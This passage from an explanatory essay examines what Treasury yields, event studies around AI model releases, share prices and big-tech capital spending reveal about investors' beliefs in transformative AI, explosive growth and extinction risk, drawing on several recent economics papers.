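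Three weeks later, AI shares fell sharply in the week of the US midterm elections, as investors worried that data centres would face stricter regulation and be harder to get permits for. Brooks called this a perfect natural experiment. He reasoned that if the AI boom had been driving up long-term yields, they should fall when the boom was in doubt.

He looked at the 10y10y forward rate, the interest rate on a ten-year loan starting in ten years. On 4 August, for example, the ten-year yield was 4.63% and the twenty-year yield was 5.18%. An investor earning 4.63% a year in the first decade would need to earn about 5.73% a year in the second to average 5.18% over the twenty years, so the forward rate was about 5.73%. This rate excludes most of what investors expect from the Federal Reserve over the next few years.

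In the week of the sell-off, two-year and ten-year yields fell, but the forward rate did not. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) concluded that long-term yields are high "because of mounting fiscal stress, not because of AI".

Brooks also cited the jobs report at the end of the week, which showed that employers had added 165,000 jobs when forecasters expected 70,000. The two-year yield rose by 5 basis points. Brooks argued that if investors thought US growth depended on AI, the yield would have risen less than usual after such a surprise. But the two-year yield mostly reflects what investors expect the Federal Reserve to do next, so it is weak evidence about why thirty-year yields are high.

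The forward rate is better evidence, because a belief in an AI boom in the late 2030s would show up there. It counts against the idea that AI borrowing accounts for most of the rise in long-term yields. Ma (2026) reported Brooks's argument in *Fortune*, but the headline, *The market bloodbath just exposed Wall Street's true fears about U.S. debt*, goes too far in treating the matter as settled.

In a natural experiment, only one thing should change, but the election that set off the sell-off could also change taxes and government spending. If investors came to expect larger deficits, far-forward rates would rise for that reason, which could hide a fall caused by AI. The strong jobs report also pushed yields up in the same week.

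AI and the public debt, which Brooks treats as rival explanations, may be connected. Lustig and colleagues argue that faster growth from AI would make government debt safer. If they are right, bad news about AI would push far-forward rates down by lowering expected growth and up by worsening the government's finances. These effects could offset each other and leave the forward rate unchanged.

The bad news in November was about permits and regulation, which affect how many data centres companies can build in the next few years. Investors who expected transformative AI around 2040 would have had little reason to change their minds.

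Any effect the sell-off had on yields soon disappeared. By Morningstar's figures, the thirty-year yield fell by about 5 basis points that week and rose by 22 the next, its largest weekly rise since April 2025. The ten-year real yield rose from 2.63% on 6 November to 2.92% on 16 November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). Yields move too much from week to week for a single week to show what has driven them over a year.

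### How much belief in AI the level allows

A real yield of 3.28% is compatible with a wide range of growth forecasts, but not with 30% a year. With impatience at 1% and no uncertainty, the Ramsey rule implies growth of 2.3% a year if γ is 1. If γ is 0.5, about the average that Chow and colleagues estimated from their data on 89 countries, the rule implies 4.6%.

Their original post also fits a line through past real yields and the growth that followed, a cruder method that they warned readers not to take too seriously. On that line, a ten-year real yield of 1.6%, the US figure at the end of 2022, corresponds to growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and Britain's −0.2% corresponds to 0.7%. The US yield of 2.91% on 2 December 2026 corresponds to about 4%. The level of yields would therefore look much the same whether investors expected ordinary growth, a boom like that of the late 1990s,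 or anything in between.

The level of long-term rates is harder to interpret when investors consider an extreme outcome merely possible. An economist can apply the earlier formula for a bond that may become worthless in reverse, by assuming what the real yield would have been without AI, attributing the rest of the actual yield to AI, and calculating the implied probability. The next table shows the results for the yields of 2 December.

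| Assumed real yield without AI | Probability that money is worthless by 2036 (from the 10-year yield) | Probability that money is worthless by 2056 (from the 30-year yield) |
|---|---|---|
| −1% | 32% | 72% |
| 0% | 25% | 63% |
| 1% | 17% | 50% |
| 2% | 9% | 32% |
| 2.5% | 4% | 21% |

The ten-year real yield was below −1% in early 2022, when interest rates were extraordinarily low. Even if it would have been −1% again in 2026 without AI, the ten-year column implies that investors would see less than a one-in-three chance that money will be worthless by 2036. The probabilities in the table would be a third higher if money kept a quarter of its value. The yield is therefore hard to reconcile with a widespread belief that transformative AI will probably arrive within ten years, unless something else, such as fear of a disaster that people survive, is holding yields down by several percentage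 points.

The same column is also consistent with less confident beliefs. If the real yield would have been 2% without AI, the rest of the observed yield implies a 9% chance that money will be worthless within ten years, close to the 10% that Evan Hubinger gives as his minimum for extinction. If it would have been 2.5%, the implied chance is 4%. Choosing between these figures requires knowing the yield without AI to within half a percentage point, and the people who study the other causes disagree about which matters most.

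The limit is even looser over thirty years, and it has loosened further since the debate began. The thirty-year real yield averaged about 1% in the 2010s. If it would have stayed there without AI, the yield at the end of 2022 was consistent with up to a 16% chance that money would be worthless in thirty years. Under the same assumption, the yield in December 2026 is consistent with up to a 50% chance.

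Most of the increase in long-term rates probably has other causes, so it isn't good evidence that investors have become more worried or more hopeful about AI. But in 2023 Chow and colleagues could argue that rates were too low for investors to have much belief in transformative AI, and at December 2026 yields that argument is harder to make for any arrival date beyond the next decade.

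## How bond yields move when new AI models are released

The level of interest rates reflects wars, deficits and central bank policy as well as any beliefs about AI. An event study tries to isolate the effect of AI by looking only at how prices change around particular dates, such as the releases of new models. If other news coincides with the releases only by chance, its effects should roughly average out across them, leaving any tendency for yields to move the same way around each release.

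This is how Andrews and Farboodi, economists at MIT and Cornell, found that long-term yields fall around new models, contrary to the standard theory.

### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covers 30 dates, from OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 to its release of GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. Sixteen of the dates fall in 2025. Andrews and Farboodi counted major updates to the main models of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. They chose these laboratories because their models appeared most consistently near the top of Arena, a website that ranks models by asking users which of two anonymous answers they prefer.

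One study tracked bond yields from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each AI model release in its sample to 30 trading days after it. On average, yields fell by more than 10 basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release. A fall of 10 basis points raises the price of a bond that makes a single payment in thirty years by about 3%. Yields on Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS) fell too, so lower expected inflation cannot be the whole explanation.

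Many of the windows overlap, so a simple average counts some days several times. For their main results, Andrews and Farboodi therefore used a regression to estimate how much yields typically change on each day relative to a release, such as ten days before or three days after. When a day falls into several windows, the regression treats that day's change in yields as the sum of several effects, one for each release. They then added up the daily estimates to get the total change over windows of 15 and 30 trading days on each side of a release.

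### Testing whether the falls are chance

Yields move every day for many reasons, and they could easily fall on average across 30 dates picked at random. Andrews and Farboodi used two tests to judge how surprising their result is.

The permutation test repeats the whole calculation 5,000 times, each time replacing the real release dates with random trading days but keeping the same number in each calendar year. The p-value is the share of repetitions that produce a change at least as large as the real one, in either direction. It estimates the probability of a change that large if releases have no effect on yields. Economists usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05, and some accept 0.10 as weak evidence.

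The permutation test assumes that the timing of releases within a year is random. But one laboratory's release may prompt another's a few days later. The time-shift test allows for this by keeping the real release dates and their clusters, and shifting the history of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days. If yields respond to releases, the fall should be unusually large when yields are not shifted. This test instead assumes that daily changes in yields follow the same statistical pattern throughout the period. It also needs 199 trading days of data after the last release, so it leaves out releases after 7 July 2025 and uses only 22 of the 30 dates.

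The table shows the p-values for some of the bonds. Andrews and Farboodi tested 12 series of yields, which gave them 12 chances of finding something by luck. In the last row, they corrected for this by comparing the most extreme change across all 12 series with the most extreme change that chance would produce.

| Bond | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
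|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year Treasury | below 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| 30-year Treasury | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| 10-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 20-year TIPS | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| All 12 series, corrected | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |

With the 15-day window, the fall remains significant at the 5% level in the permutation test and at the 10% level in the time-shift test. With the 30-day window, it is no longer significant in either. Andrews and Farboodi note that readers can also adjust for the choice between two windows by doubling each test's smaller p-value, which gives 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time-shift test.

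A longer window includes more unrelated news, so weaker results at 30 days don't rule out an effect. The 15-day window was also the main one in the 2025 versions of the paper, so the economists did not choose it after seeing the 2026 results. Still, across all releases, the evidence that yields fall is moderate at best.

### Releases that beat expectations

A release can be good or bad news about AI progress. Even an impressive model could make investors think that progress is slowing if they had expected a much better one. To tell the two cases apart, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, where more than 1,900 people have predicted when the first general AI system will appear. Here, a general AI system means a single system that can pass a demanding version of the Turing test, control robots and do well on tests of knowledge.

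They compared the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after it. The forecast date moved closer around 17 releases, which they label "faster", and further away around the other 13, which they label "slower". The next table shows the corrected p-values for each group.

| Releases | Permutation, 15 days | Permutation, 30 days | Time-shift, 15 days | Time-shift, 30 days |
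|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 faster | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 slower | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Yields clearly fell only around the faster releases. Three of the four results for this group are significant, even though the group contains only slightly more than half of the dates.

A significant result in one group and an insignificant one in the other do not prove that the groups differ, because the smaller group may be noisier. A better test uses the size of each change. Andrews and Farboodi ranked the releases by how far the Metaculus date moved and again by how far yields moved, then measured how well the two rankings agreed on a scale from −1 to 1. For the ten-year TIPS yield, the correlation was 0.61 with the 15-day window, so yields tended to fall most when forecasters brought their date forward most. The corrected p-value across all bonds was 0.003. With the 30-day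 window, the correlation fell to 0.22 and the corrected p-value rose to 0.441.

Yields did not rise around the slower releases, although bad news about AI should raise them if good news lowers them. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that these releases were not bad news. They looked at another Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040. The forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around the slower releases, compared with 1.3 points around the faster ones. A slower release may have pushed back the expected date of one milestone without making people less optimistic about AI in general. But the probability has stayed above 95% since autumn 2023, so nearly all of this evidence comes from the first few releases.

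### Whether investors changed their minds about extinction

A lower probability of extinction or of a post-scarcity economy could in theory explain the fall in yields. But it would not change the ratio between the prices of two assets that pay out on the same date. If the price ratio between ordinary Treasury bonds and TIPS of the same maturity changed, the lower probability cannot be the whole explanation.

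Suppose an ordinary bond costs $40 today, an inflation-protected bond costs $60, and each makes a single payment in twenty years. Investors then lower their estimate of the chance that money will be worthless by that date from 10% to 8%. The chance that each payment will be worth something rises from 90% to 92%, so both prices rise by 2.2%, to $40.89 and $61.33. The ordinary bond still costs two thirds as much as the inflation-protected one.

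Andrews and Farboodi found that ordinary bonds with maturities of nine years or more became more expensive relative to TIPS around the releases. Something other than the probability that money will be worthless must therefore have changed. The most obvious explanation is that investors came to expect less inflation in the long run.

They write that they "strongly reject" a changed probability as the sole cause, which is a little too strong, because the change in the ratio is only marginally significant. TIPS are also harder to sell than ordinary bonds, so the ratio could move if investors started to care more about that. And the comparison cannot exclude a change in the extinction probability alongside the change in expected inflation, because it could have contributed to the fall in both yields without affecting the ratio.

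### What the fall would mean in the standard model

Andrews and Farboodi used a simple model, much like the Ramsey rule, to infer investors' beliefs from the falls in yields. They assumed that AI affects long-run growth only after ten years, so they used TIPS prices to calculate forward rates for loans starting ten years from now. Around the average release, these rates fell by 0.098 percentage points compared with ordinary days.

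In the paper's model, more uncertainty about growth would lower forward rates most for the most distant years, because uncertainty builds up over time. Rates actually fell by about the same amount at all the horizons studied, so uncertainty seems to have played little part. The pattern fits a change in expected growth or in the probability of an extreme outcome, either of which would shift all the rates equally.

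If the whole fall reflects a lower annual probability of an extreme outcome, investors reduced that probability by the same 0.098 points per release. If the whole fall reflects lower expected growth, they reduced their forecast of annual growth by 0.098/γ points. That is 0.049 points if γ is 2, the value Andrews and Farboodi use, and 0.196 points if γ is 0.5, about the value Chow and colleagues found.

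These numbers look small until they are added up over 30 releases.

| If the whole fall comes from | Per release | Over 30 releases |
|---|---|---|
| Annual probability of an extreme outcome | −0.098 points | −2.93 points |
| Expected annual growth, γ = 2 | −0.049 points | −1.47 points |
| Expected annual growth, γ = 0.5 | −0.196 points | −5.9 points |

A probability cannot fall below zero, so investors would have had to start with an annual probability of at least 2.93%. In the model, this probability applies to each year from ten years ahead. In November 2022, investors would therefore have seen at least a 45% chance that extinction or limitless abundance would make money worthless between 2032 and 2052. Three years later, after the release of increasingly capable AI models, they would have put that chance near zero.

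This is very hard to believe. Eliminating such a probability would have lowered the thirty-year real yield by about two percentage points, but the yield rose by about one over those three years, so other factors would have had to raise it by about three. The growth version is hardly more plausible. A fall of 1.47 points in expected growth would have removed most of a normal 2% forecast, and a fall of 5.9 points would mean that investors expected the economy to shrink.

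One problem is that adding up the changes in yields around each release can count the same change more than once. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 on 12 November 2025, xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November, and Google released Gemini 3 Pro the next day. The windows around these releases cover almost the same weeks, so a single fall in yields during that time is counted three times in the total. Investors may also have revised their beliefs in the other direction between releases, and the total would leave out those revisions.

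But even the estimate for a single release seems large to Andrews and Farboodi, who call some of their model's assumptions implausible. They therefore also consider the explanations in which yields fall because workers or wealthy owners save more, or because growth makes government debt safer. They cannot tell from their data which explanation is right. They conclude only that investors take seriously the possibility that AI will have broad effects on the economy, and those effects could be far smaller than growth of 30% a year.

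### Little reaction in other prices

Yields on highly rated companies' bonds also fell around the faster releases. The S&P 500 and the share price of Nvidia, whose chips most of the laboratories use, showed no clear reaction to either faster or slower releases. The price of five-year insurance against a US default also showed no clear reaction.

The flat share prices are puzzling if releases carry important news about AI. One possible reason is that a broad index, or a company like Nvidia whose share price has many other influences, is too noisy for this test. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares US companies with one another, which removes movements of the whole market. In the three days around 29 releases by leading laboratories, shares with high exposure to AI beat those with low exposure by about 1.1%, compared with 0.3% around 36 releases by other developers.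 This suggests that share traders learn something from major releases, even if the overall index barely moves.

Treasury trading volumes were also normal, so bond traders were not rushing to buy on the day of a release. Prices can still move without much trading if investors all interpret the news the same way.

### How the paper changed

The paper has gone through several versions since July 2025, and both its sample and its message have changed.

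| Version | Releases | Laboratories | Fall in the annual probability of an extreme outcome, per release |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | 0.132 points, later corrected |
| September 2025 | 15, in 2023 and 2024 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek | 0.208 points |
| July 2026 | 30, from November 2022 to December 2025 | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI | 0.098 points |

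In *Pricing Transformative AI* (July 2025), Andrews and Farboodi reported that Treasury yields fell by an average of more than 12 basis points when new AI models were released. They concluded that investors had lowered their growth expectations, seen less existential risk, or both, and that recent releases might have made investors pessimistic about AI's effect on growth. In September, they used medians, which are less sensitive to a few extreme dates, and found that yields fell by more than 10 basis points at most maturities. They also corrected the July estimate of 0.132 points, which they had calculated from the wrong sample.

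The result surprised them. In MIT Sloan's *What the bond market has to say about generative AI*, Andrews said he had thought they might find rising growth expectations. Farboodi suggested that investors might expect AI to displace workers and increase inequality, but said they had no specific evidence for this. (The article mistakenly says that bond prices fell.) By July 2026, several economists had published models in which good news about AI lowers yields, and the paper no longer treated pessimism about growth as the natural explanation for the result.

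Some results in the older version, from September 2025, fit less well with the idea that releases bring big news. If they do, yields should move more than usual around them, whether up or down. Andrews and Farboodi found that the changes were typically the same size as around random dates and that only their direction was unusual, and they acknowledged that they had expected the opposite. The fall in yields was also weaker in 2024 than in 2023, and by the end of the window it was no longer significant in the 2024 data alone.

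The versions also use different dates for some releases. The 2025 versions date xAI's Grok 1.5 to 28 March 2024, and the 2026 version to 15 May. The 2026 version also moves Google's Gemini 2.0 from 11 December 2024 to 30 January 2025, and replaces the full release of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 with an early preview in September. Each choice is defensible, because laboratories often announce a model, let some customers try it and only later open it to everyone. Yields fall with both sets of dates, which is mildly reassuring. But with so few events, the choice of dates can affect which results count as significant.

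The decline in the estimate from 0.208 to 0.098 points is harder to interpret because the 2026 version both added releases and switched from ordinary bonds with maturities of up to ten years to TIPS with maturities of up to twenty.

### Open and closed models

Nearly all the models in these samples are closed-weight, meaning the developer keeps their parameters secret and customers can use them only through the developer's service. Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Meta, DeepSeek, the Chinese company Alibaba and the French company Mistral had released many open-weight models by 2025.

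Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added these releases. Björkegren, an economist at Columbia University, wanted to understand why the falls in yields reported in 2025 were so large. He calculated that those falls implied that releases in 2023 and 2024 had left long-term yields 1.5 percentage points lower than they would otherwise have been. His sample contains 47 models released between November 2022 and August 2025, 24 closed and 23 open.

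He confirmed that yields fall around closed releases, but they rise around open ones. The table shows the estimated change in the thirty-year Treasury yield, in basis points, since 15 trading days before the release.

| Day | Closed models | Open models | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days before release | −9.0 | +7.5 | 16.6 |
| 1 day before release | −12.2 | +4.7 | 16.9 |
| Release day | −13.4 | +5.7 | 19.0 |
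| 15 days after release | −17.6 | +12.8 | 30.4 |

After 15 days, bond yields are lower around closed releases (p = 0.01) and higher around open ones (p = 0.06), with a p-value below 0.01 for the difference between them. Björkegren found an average effect close to zero across all releases. TIPS yields follow the same pattern, but the difference is only 15 to 18 basis points, so part of the gap in nominal yields comes from expected inflation, which rises around open releases and falls around closed ones.

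The difference in yields between open and closed releases is a problem for any explanation in which investors simply respond to progress in AI. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts of general AI move in similar ways around both. Closed models tend to be more capable, but Björkegren found no meaningful difference in yields when he divided releases by their Arena score or by how far they were behind the best model at the time. Whether a Chinese company had developed an open model also made no difference.

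Investors may care who will profit from AI. A better closed model mainly benefits its developer, whereas an open one lets many companies build their own products. If those companies borrow to invest, open releases could push yields up. Closed releases could push yields down if they concentrate wealth among people who save most of it. Björkegren suggests the first mechanism as one possibility but has no direct evidence for it. Taken literally, the standard economic model would imply that closed releases make investors expect slower growth or less extinction risk, and that open releases do the reverse. Some people consider open models more dangerous because users can remove their safeguards, but it is hard to see why a more capable closed model would make extinction less likely.

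His results also conflict with Andrews and Farboodi's finding that yields fell more when Metaculus forecasters had moved their date forward. Across his 47 releases, yields behaved much the same whether forecasters had moved their date forward or back. Among closed releases alone, yields did fall more when the date had moved forward, but the estimate was extremely imprecise.

In the 2026 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi tested a longer list of 44 release dates that included Meta and DeepSeek. Yields still fell around the faster releases, though with less statistical significance. This check does not contradict Björkegren, because only 14 of the added dates came from companies with open models, compared with 23 open releases in his sample.

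### Overlapping windows

A window of 30 trading days on each side of a release covers 61 days, so the windows for thirty releases add up to 1,830 days. The whole period contains only about 800 trading days, so the average day falls in more than two windows, and hardly any day in 2025 falls outside all of them. Even the shorter windows add up to 930 days, so either window length leaves few days for comparison.

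Between 30 January and 27 February 2025, the four laboratories released five models on five dates. If yields fell in the middle of February for some unrelated reason, that fall would lie inside all five windows. Dividing the fall among the releases in the regression requires assuming that every release has the same effect and that the effects add up. Andrews and Farboodi call this an imperfect solution but think it better than ignoring the overlap.

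The problem is worse when open and closed releases are expected to have opposite effects. OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. The 31-day windows around the two releases share 29 days, so the regression models yield movements on those days as the sum of a rise and a fall. Its estimates of the two effects therefore depend almost entirely on yield movements around other releases.

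PIMCO counted only the change on the day of each release, which avoids overlapping windows. The real interest rate for the five years starting five years ahead fell by a total of about 100 basis points on 43 release days since January 2023, an average of 2.3 per release day, but rose by about 100 over the whole period. If this rate normally moves by about 6 basis points a day, the total over 43 random days would have a standard deviation of about 39 basis points, so a fall of 100 would be unusual. But PIMCO did not test this formally, and it is an investor whose article argues that AI is good for bonds.

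### Falls that begin before the release

In both studies, yields start to fall well before the new model is public. Andrews and Farboodi put the start at about 10 to 15 trading days before the release. In Björkegren's data, about half of the fall around closed releases has happened by five trading days before the release, and about 70% by the day before.

The favourable explanation is that information about new models leaks before their release. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had access to GPT-4.5 seven days before its release, and British and American government institutes tested o1 in advance. Rumours also circulate, and on the betting site Polymarket, the odds on GPT-5's release date began to move four days before the release.

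It would be strange, though, if such leaks reached traders of thirty-year government bonds and moved prices in one of the world's largest markets, but had no clear effect on Nvidia's share price. The timing also fits the possibility that the releases happened to follow periods when yields were already falling for reasons unrelated to AI.

A repeated fall in yields before release dates is also hard to reconcile with efficient markets. Anyone who noticed the pattern in 2023 could have bought long-term bonds whenever a release seemed two or three weeks away. As more traders did this, the fall should have moved earlier and then disappeared. Investors can still be surprised in the same direction for a few years if AI keeps improving faster than they expect, but they should eventually adjust their expectations.

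### Few events and many other causes

Some release dates coincide with other shocks to the bond market. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released its first Claude model on 14 March 2023, four days after the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, when frightened investors were buying government bonds. Andrews and Farboodi repeated their analysis, leaving out each possible set of one, two or three releases in turn. Leaving out any single date makes little difference. When some combinations of two or three are left out, yields still fall around the faster releases, but the result is no longer statistically significant.

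They also adjusted for surprises in economic data, expected stock market volatility and the tone of economic news, and the fall in yields around the faster releases remained significant at longer maturities. It also remained significant when they drew their random dates only from days with other important events, such as Federal Reserve meetings, inflation reports or government bond auctions. These checks make it unlikely that yields fell simply because laboratories tend to release models near such events. They are less able to rule out a coincidence lasting several weeks, because the adjustment for economic surprises captures only the news that the index measures.

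Dividing the period by year leaves very few events in each group. In 2024, for example, there were only three faster releases and four slower ones. Yields fell around the faster releases in all three years, which is evidence for a real effect. Yields around the slower releases fell in some years and rose in others.

More releases will help only if they are far enough apart. The windows around release dates overlap more each year because laboratories release models more often, so the 16 dates in 2025 add less information than 16 isolated events would.

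### Why a growing fear of extinction could go unnoticed

An event study measures changes in beliefs, so it cannot show how likely investors thought extinction was beforehand. An investor who thinks there is a 10% chance of extinction and expects steady progress has no reason to change her estimate when a laboratory releases the model she expected. Bond prices would still reflect her estimate, even though yields would not move.

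The test would probably also miss a gradual increase in fear. Suppose each release raised the probability that money will be worthless in thirty years by one percentage point, starting from 10%. By the formula for a bond that may become worthless, the first increase would add about 4 basis points to the thirty-year yield. In Björkegren's data, even a rise of 13 basis points around open releases was only marginally significant. Thirty such increases would take the probability to 40% and add about 135 basis points to the yield. Yet the average effect of a release would be too small to distinguish from ordinary movements in the bond market.

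## What stock prices and corporate investment imply

Share prices and companies' spending plans respond to AI far more visibly than bond yields do, but it is harder to estimate the probability of transformative AI from them.

### What growth and extinction do to a share price

A share entitles its owner to part of a company's dividends for as long as the company lasts. If dividends grow at a rate g and investors discount future payments at a rate k, the share's price-dividend ratio (its price divided by its annual dividend) is 1/(k − g). Faster economic growth raises g because companies earn more, but it also raises k, for the same reason it raises interest rates.

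The Ramsey rule shows how far these effects offset each other. Suppose dividends grow as fast as consumption, at rate μ, and stop if humanity goes extinct. Ignoring uncertainty, k is ρ + δ + γμ, so the price-dividend ratio is

1 / (ρ + δ + (γ − 1)μ)

The table sets impatience at 1%, as before, and assumes that growth continues at the same rate forever.

| What investors expect | Price-dividend ratio, γ = 1 | Price-dividend ratio, γ = 2 |
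|---|---|---|
| 2% growth, no extinction risk | 100 | 33 |
| 2% growth, 1% chance of extinction each year | 50 | 25 |
| 30% growth, no extinction risk | 100 | 3 |

If γ is 1, growth drops out of the formula, so share prices are the same whether investors expect growth of 2% or 30%. If γ is 2, a switch to expecting 30% would cut share prices by about 90%. If γ is below 1, as the data Chow and colleagues collected suggest, the same switch would raise them. An economist therefore has to know γ to tell whether high share prices are evidence for or against explosive growth.

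Extinction risk lowers share prices whatever γ is. If γ is 1, a 1% annual risk halves the price of a share but lowers the price of a thirty-year bond by only 26%, because much of a share's value comes from dividends more than thirty years away. Rising profits could easily hide such a fall.

The gains from AI may also go to companies whose shares the public can't buy. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) points out that founders and early investors hold much of the relevant equity, and that some of the relevant firms may not exist yet. In 1990, an investor who foresaw the internet could not buy shares in Amazon or Google. AI could likewise make the world much richer while the shares in today's indices stagnate.

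### What spending on data centres implies

Companies' capital spending also reflects what they expect from AI. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) uses the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle to estimate the productivity gains these companies must expect from AI. Jessica Wachter is an economist at Wharton, and Jonathan Wachter works for the hedge fund Point72. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022 and $381 billion in 2025, and forecasts for 2026 total about $755 billion.

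The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. Occasionally a boom multiplies the AI sector's productivity by some factor m, and companies then want m times as much AI capital. Wachter and Wachter treat all the spending from 2024 to 2027 as a response to one such boom.

They assume that a quarter of AI equipment wears out each year and that the $155 billion spent in 2022 only replaced what had worn out. The five companies therefore owned $620 billion of AI capital before the boom. Expanding this to m times its size costs 620 × (m − 1). Replacing worn-out equipment costs a quarter of the old stock in the first year and a quarter of the new, larger stock in each of the next three. In billions of dollars, total spending over the four years is

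620 × (m − 1 + 0.25 + 0.75m) = 620 × (1.75m − 0.75)

Setting this equal to the $2,452 billion of actual and projected spending gives m = 2.69. Almost half of that total is an estimate for 2027, a year for which none of the companies had issued a forecast. If they spent only as much in 2027 as in 2026, m would still be about 2.4.

The AI sector produced only about 3% of output before the boom, so a near-tripling of its productivity adds just 5.4% to GDP by 2030, or 0.8 percentage points a year.

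The paper's larger growth figures come from assuming a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029 and again in 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty, and they note that forecasts of advanced AI also vary widely.

| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | Total GDP added by AI by 2030 | Added growth per year | AI's share of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
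| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5.4% | 0.8 points | 8% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.7% | 2.8 points | 19% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58.2% | 8.3 points | 39% |

(The paper's introduction gives about 40% for the last scenario's GDP gain, but its abstract and results give 58%.)

None of these scenarios is transformative in the sense Chow and colleagues use. Seven years of 30% growth would multiply GDP by more than six, while the most extreme scenario multiplies it by about 1.6. Companies can therefore justify their spending without expecting anything like explosive growth. The data alone support only the first row.

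Wachter and Wachter use share prices to estimate the annual chance of an AI boom after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were 1.06% of its price. Wachter and Wachter estimate that investors require a return of about 8% after inflation, which is the thirty-year TIPS yield of 2.7% plus a 5% risk premium. If the ratio of price to dividends is 1/(k − g), where k is the required return and g is dividend growth, dividends must grow by about 7% a year. A boom adds 169% to the AI sector's productivity, so a 4% annual chance of one produces roughly 7% growth a year on average.

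The simulated effects on GDP vary widely. In simulations that start from the moderate scenario, AI adds 30% to GDP by 2050 on average, ranging from 5% at the 10th percentile to 58% at the 90th. In those that start from the singularity scenario, it adds 231% on average, ranging from 58% to 440%. In 44% of the simulations, no further boom occurs between 2030 and 2050.

The 4% figure is sensitive to its assumptions. If investors require a premium of 4% instead of 5%, implied growth falls by a percentage point. The dividend yield leaves out share buybacks, which also return money to shareholders, so total payouts don't need to grow as fast as the calculation suggests. And the calculation attributes all dividend growth to AI, although profits grew before AI too.

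### Why these booms barely move interest rates

Wachter and Wachter also calculate that, with risk aversion at 3 and AI already dominating the economy, a 4% annual chance of such a boom raises the safe interest rate only from 3.63% to 4.16%. In this calculation the booms add about 3.7 percentage points to average growth, and if that growth were certain, the safe rate would rise by the same amount. The rate rises by only about half a point because the growth comes in rare jumps that savers can't count on.

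The extra return investors require on shares rises much more, from 0.39% to 3.53%. Shares pay most after a boom, when people are rich and value an extra dollar less, so investors hold them only if the average return is high. Wachter and Wachter add that faster growth would make government debt safer, which could offset another 20 to 40 basis points of the rise in rates. Treasury yields might then barely rise, even if investors expected AI to raise growth substantially.

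This part of the paper is hard to reconcile with its earlier use of share prices. Here the market's total value is always 49.5 times annual consumption, with or without booms, because the effects of faster growth and higher required returns cancel out. A high price-dividend ratio would therefore not be evidence of coming booms. Wachter and Wachter can infer a 4% probability from share prices only because they hold the required return at 8% in the earlier calculation.

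### Whether the managers are right

All of this assumes that companies are not, on the whole, wasting their money. Wachter and Wachter use revealed preference, inferring what people believe from what they pay for. They acknowledge that this identifies the boom managers think has happened, and managers may be mistaken. In the late 1990s, for example, telecommunications companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers then needed.

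Companies could also overspend without misjudging the technology. If each expects to win most of the market, their combined investment will exceed what the market can support. To test this, Wachter and Wachter repeated the calculation for each company as if it would be the only survivor. The implied increase in productivity was still large, from a factor of 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle. But this doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company that expects to take over its rivals' customers needs more data centres even if AI becomes no more productive.

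Managers can also invest too little. Some are cautious by temperament, and a company with a monopoly may hold back capacity to keep prices high. In these cases the true boom would be larger than the estimate.

The data contain almost no information about extinction risk, even if managers are perfectly rational. Servers in this model last about four years, so a manager can decide whether to buy one without a view about 2040. If she saw a 1% annual chance of extinction, her required return would rise from 15% to about 16%. The model implies that she would then want roughly 4% less AI capital, a difference too small to detect when the stock of that capital is nearly tripling.

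### AI shares as insurance

High prices for AI shares could reflect fear as well as hope. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, considers households that expect AI to take their livelihoods and buy AI shares to own part of what replaces them.

His model has a small chance each year of an "AI singularity", a sudden leap in AI's productivity. When one occurs, total consumption rises by half, but ordinary households' share of it falls by half, so they consume a quarter less than before. The rest goes to the owners of private AI capital. Dividends from listed AI companies rise from 15% to 32% of all dividends and become 3.2 times as large in absolute terms. With γ at 4, an extra dollar is also worth about 3.2 times as much to a household that has lost a quarter of its consumption.

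AI shares therefore pay the most when households most need the money. Stakes in the private companies would protect households better, but households can't buy them, so they bid up the listed shares. The next table shows price-dividend ratios when the chance of a singularity is 1% a year.

| Chance that a singularity ends in extinction | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
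| 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 5% | 24.8 | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 23.2 | 12.6 | 1.8 |
| 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

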